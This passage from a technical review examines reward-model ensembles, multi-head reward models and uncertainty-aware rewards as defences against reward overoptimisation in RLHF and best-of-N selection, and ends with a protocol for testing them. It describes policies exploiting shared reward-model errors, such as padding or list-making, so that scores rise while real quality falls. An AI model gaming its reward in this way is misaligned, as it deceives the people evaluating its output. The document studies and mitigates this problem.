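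Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their evaluation. Their main evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they used a language-model judge that wasn't trained on that data, they found more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

The studies also disagree about the best rule. Most of the small models in the earlier study were trained with a quarter of their labels reversed, which should make individual members unreliable and cautious rules more useful. Eisenstein and colleagues' smaller models also gained slightly from cautious rules, which fits this explanation. The mean therefore seems the better default for large, well-trained members, and the cautious rules are worth testing when the members are small or the labels are poor.

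Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why disagreement can't reveal shared errors. Suppose each of J members makes an error c + u, where c is the same for every member and u is the member's own. Averaging shrinks only the u part, and the expected disagreement is

Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

which doesn't contain c at all. If every member overrates lists by one point, their scores look exactly as they would if lists really were one point better. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so a team needs an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, under their assumptions about the errors, the average overrating of the best of K answers is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant for the prompt, where v bounds the spread of the mean's error. Going from 16 to 256 answers raises this limit by 41%.

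One experiment used five existing reward models to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model on each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing by the mean of their scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the single reward model that had looked best beforehand. The minimum and the penalised score reached 10.8%, one more problem than the mean. The full ensemble beat the five single models by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The accuracies are low because the language model rarely solved the problems.

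In another of their tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because the researchers used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four models share.

### Several heads on one backbone

Running a full ensemble during reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain, and proposes a cautious form of best-of-N that needs no other reward models.

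In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble from three linear heads on one shared backbone and used the lowest of the three scores. They trained the heads together with the backbone, unlike RewardUQ, which keeps the backbone frozen. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion.

Over 15 epochs of reinforcement learning, the policy overoptimised against a single reward model. The three-headed model reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, with much less memory. It also needed only one epoch of reward-model training, while the separate models were trained for three epochs each.

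This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one dataset and one size of reward model. The comparison was also with an ensemble of three, which Coste and colleagues had found noticeably worse than an ensemble of four. The heads also all use the same backbone features, so they should be at least as likely to share errors as Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuned models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a study that compared linear heads with LoRA adapters found the adapters more effective against overoptimisation. A team that has the compute for the extra passes through the backbone should therefore test adapters too.

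### Replacing the rules with a distribution over rewards

Some recent proposals treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution instead of a single number. Best-of-N selection can then pick the answer whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers all three of the rules above. It replaces the reward r with

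−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution, or over the members of an ensemble. A very large β gives the mean and a β close to zero gives the minimum. If the distribution is normal, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the penalised score with λ = 1/(2β).

For answers A and B above, the exact formula with β = 1 gives 1.11 and 1.20, close to the penalised scores of 1.14 and 1.20. At β = 0.1, the exact formula gives A 0.41, just above its lowest member score, while the penalised score is −2.13, far below every member's score. A strong variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than taking the minimum.

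The proposal removes one setting by reusing β from the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. This default looks doubtful in practice, because Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, while the formula would set λ to 50. Hahami and colleagues allow the two values of β to differ, but then the team has a setting to tune again. Best-of-N selection has no KL penalty to take β from. Hahami and colleagues also calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71%, even for a normal distribution. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence that the formula improves an assistant.

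Pan and colleagues' model predicts an interval for each reward, and they use the interval's width to reduce the influence of uncertain scores. Their method modifies GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In their example, a padded answer scores 20 and a helpful one scores 8, while the group average is 9. GRPO then pushes the assistant away from the helpful answer because its score is below average.

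One remedy multiplies each answer's result by S/(S + U), where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards in the group and U is the uncertainty of that answer's score. With S = 1, this factor is 0.8 for an answer with U = 0.25 and 0.2 for one with U = 4.

Pan and colleagues' experiments only test prediction. On the half of the test answers that each method was most certain about, their model explained 54.3% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative and 39.5% for an ensemble. It also came first on two other datasets. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work, so it is not yet known whether these better estimates reduce overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning may also make the intervals less reliable, because it moves the assistant's answers away from the kind used to calibrate them.

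### How to check whether an ensemble helps

The results depend so much on the labels, the members and the width of the search that a team should run its own test:

1. Take several hundred prompts that no reward model has seen, and generate as many answers to each as the service will use, plus a larger set of perhaps four times as many. The answers should come from the team's own assistant.
2. Score every answer with every member, and centre each member's scores within each prompt.
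3. Record which answer each method would choose: the best single member, the mean, the minimum and the penalised score. Include a larger single model that costs about the same to run as the ensemble. Choose λ on separate prompts.
4. Have people compare the chosen answers without knowing which method chose them, or use a program if the answers are checkable. Another reward model trained on the same preference pairs is a poor substitute.
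5. Repeat this at several values of N, and compare the rise in the ensemble's score with the rise in judged quality. If the score keeps rising while quality stays flat or falls, reduce N.
6. Compare the chosen answers with unselected ones for length, lists, copying and refusals. A large change that every member rewards is a sign of a shared error, and adding similar members won't fix it.

People need to judge only the prompts on which two methods choose different answers. If the ensemble mean and the best single member choose different answers on 200 of 500 prompts, 200 comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate on those prompts to within about seven points. A true win rate of 58% would be barely detectable, so confirming a smaller gain from the ensemble would take more prompts.

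When a program can check every answer, the team can reuse one large set of answers for all smaller values of n. It sorts the N answers from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i is the best of n randomly drawn answers with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Weighting each answer's quality by its probability gives the expected result of best-of-n without generating anything new.

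An ensemble that passes this test may still fail in reinforcement learning, because training produces answers the starting assistant would rarely write. For that use, the team should train one assistant with the ensemble and one with the best single model, try several KL penalties for each, and repeat steps 4 and 6 on answers from checkpoints saved during training. *Whether or Where?* (2026) likewise presents its diagnostic for overrated top answers as a pre-deployment audit that requires independent verification of the answers' true quality.
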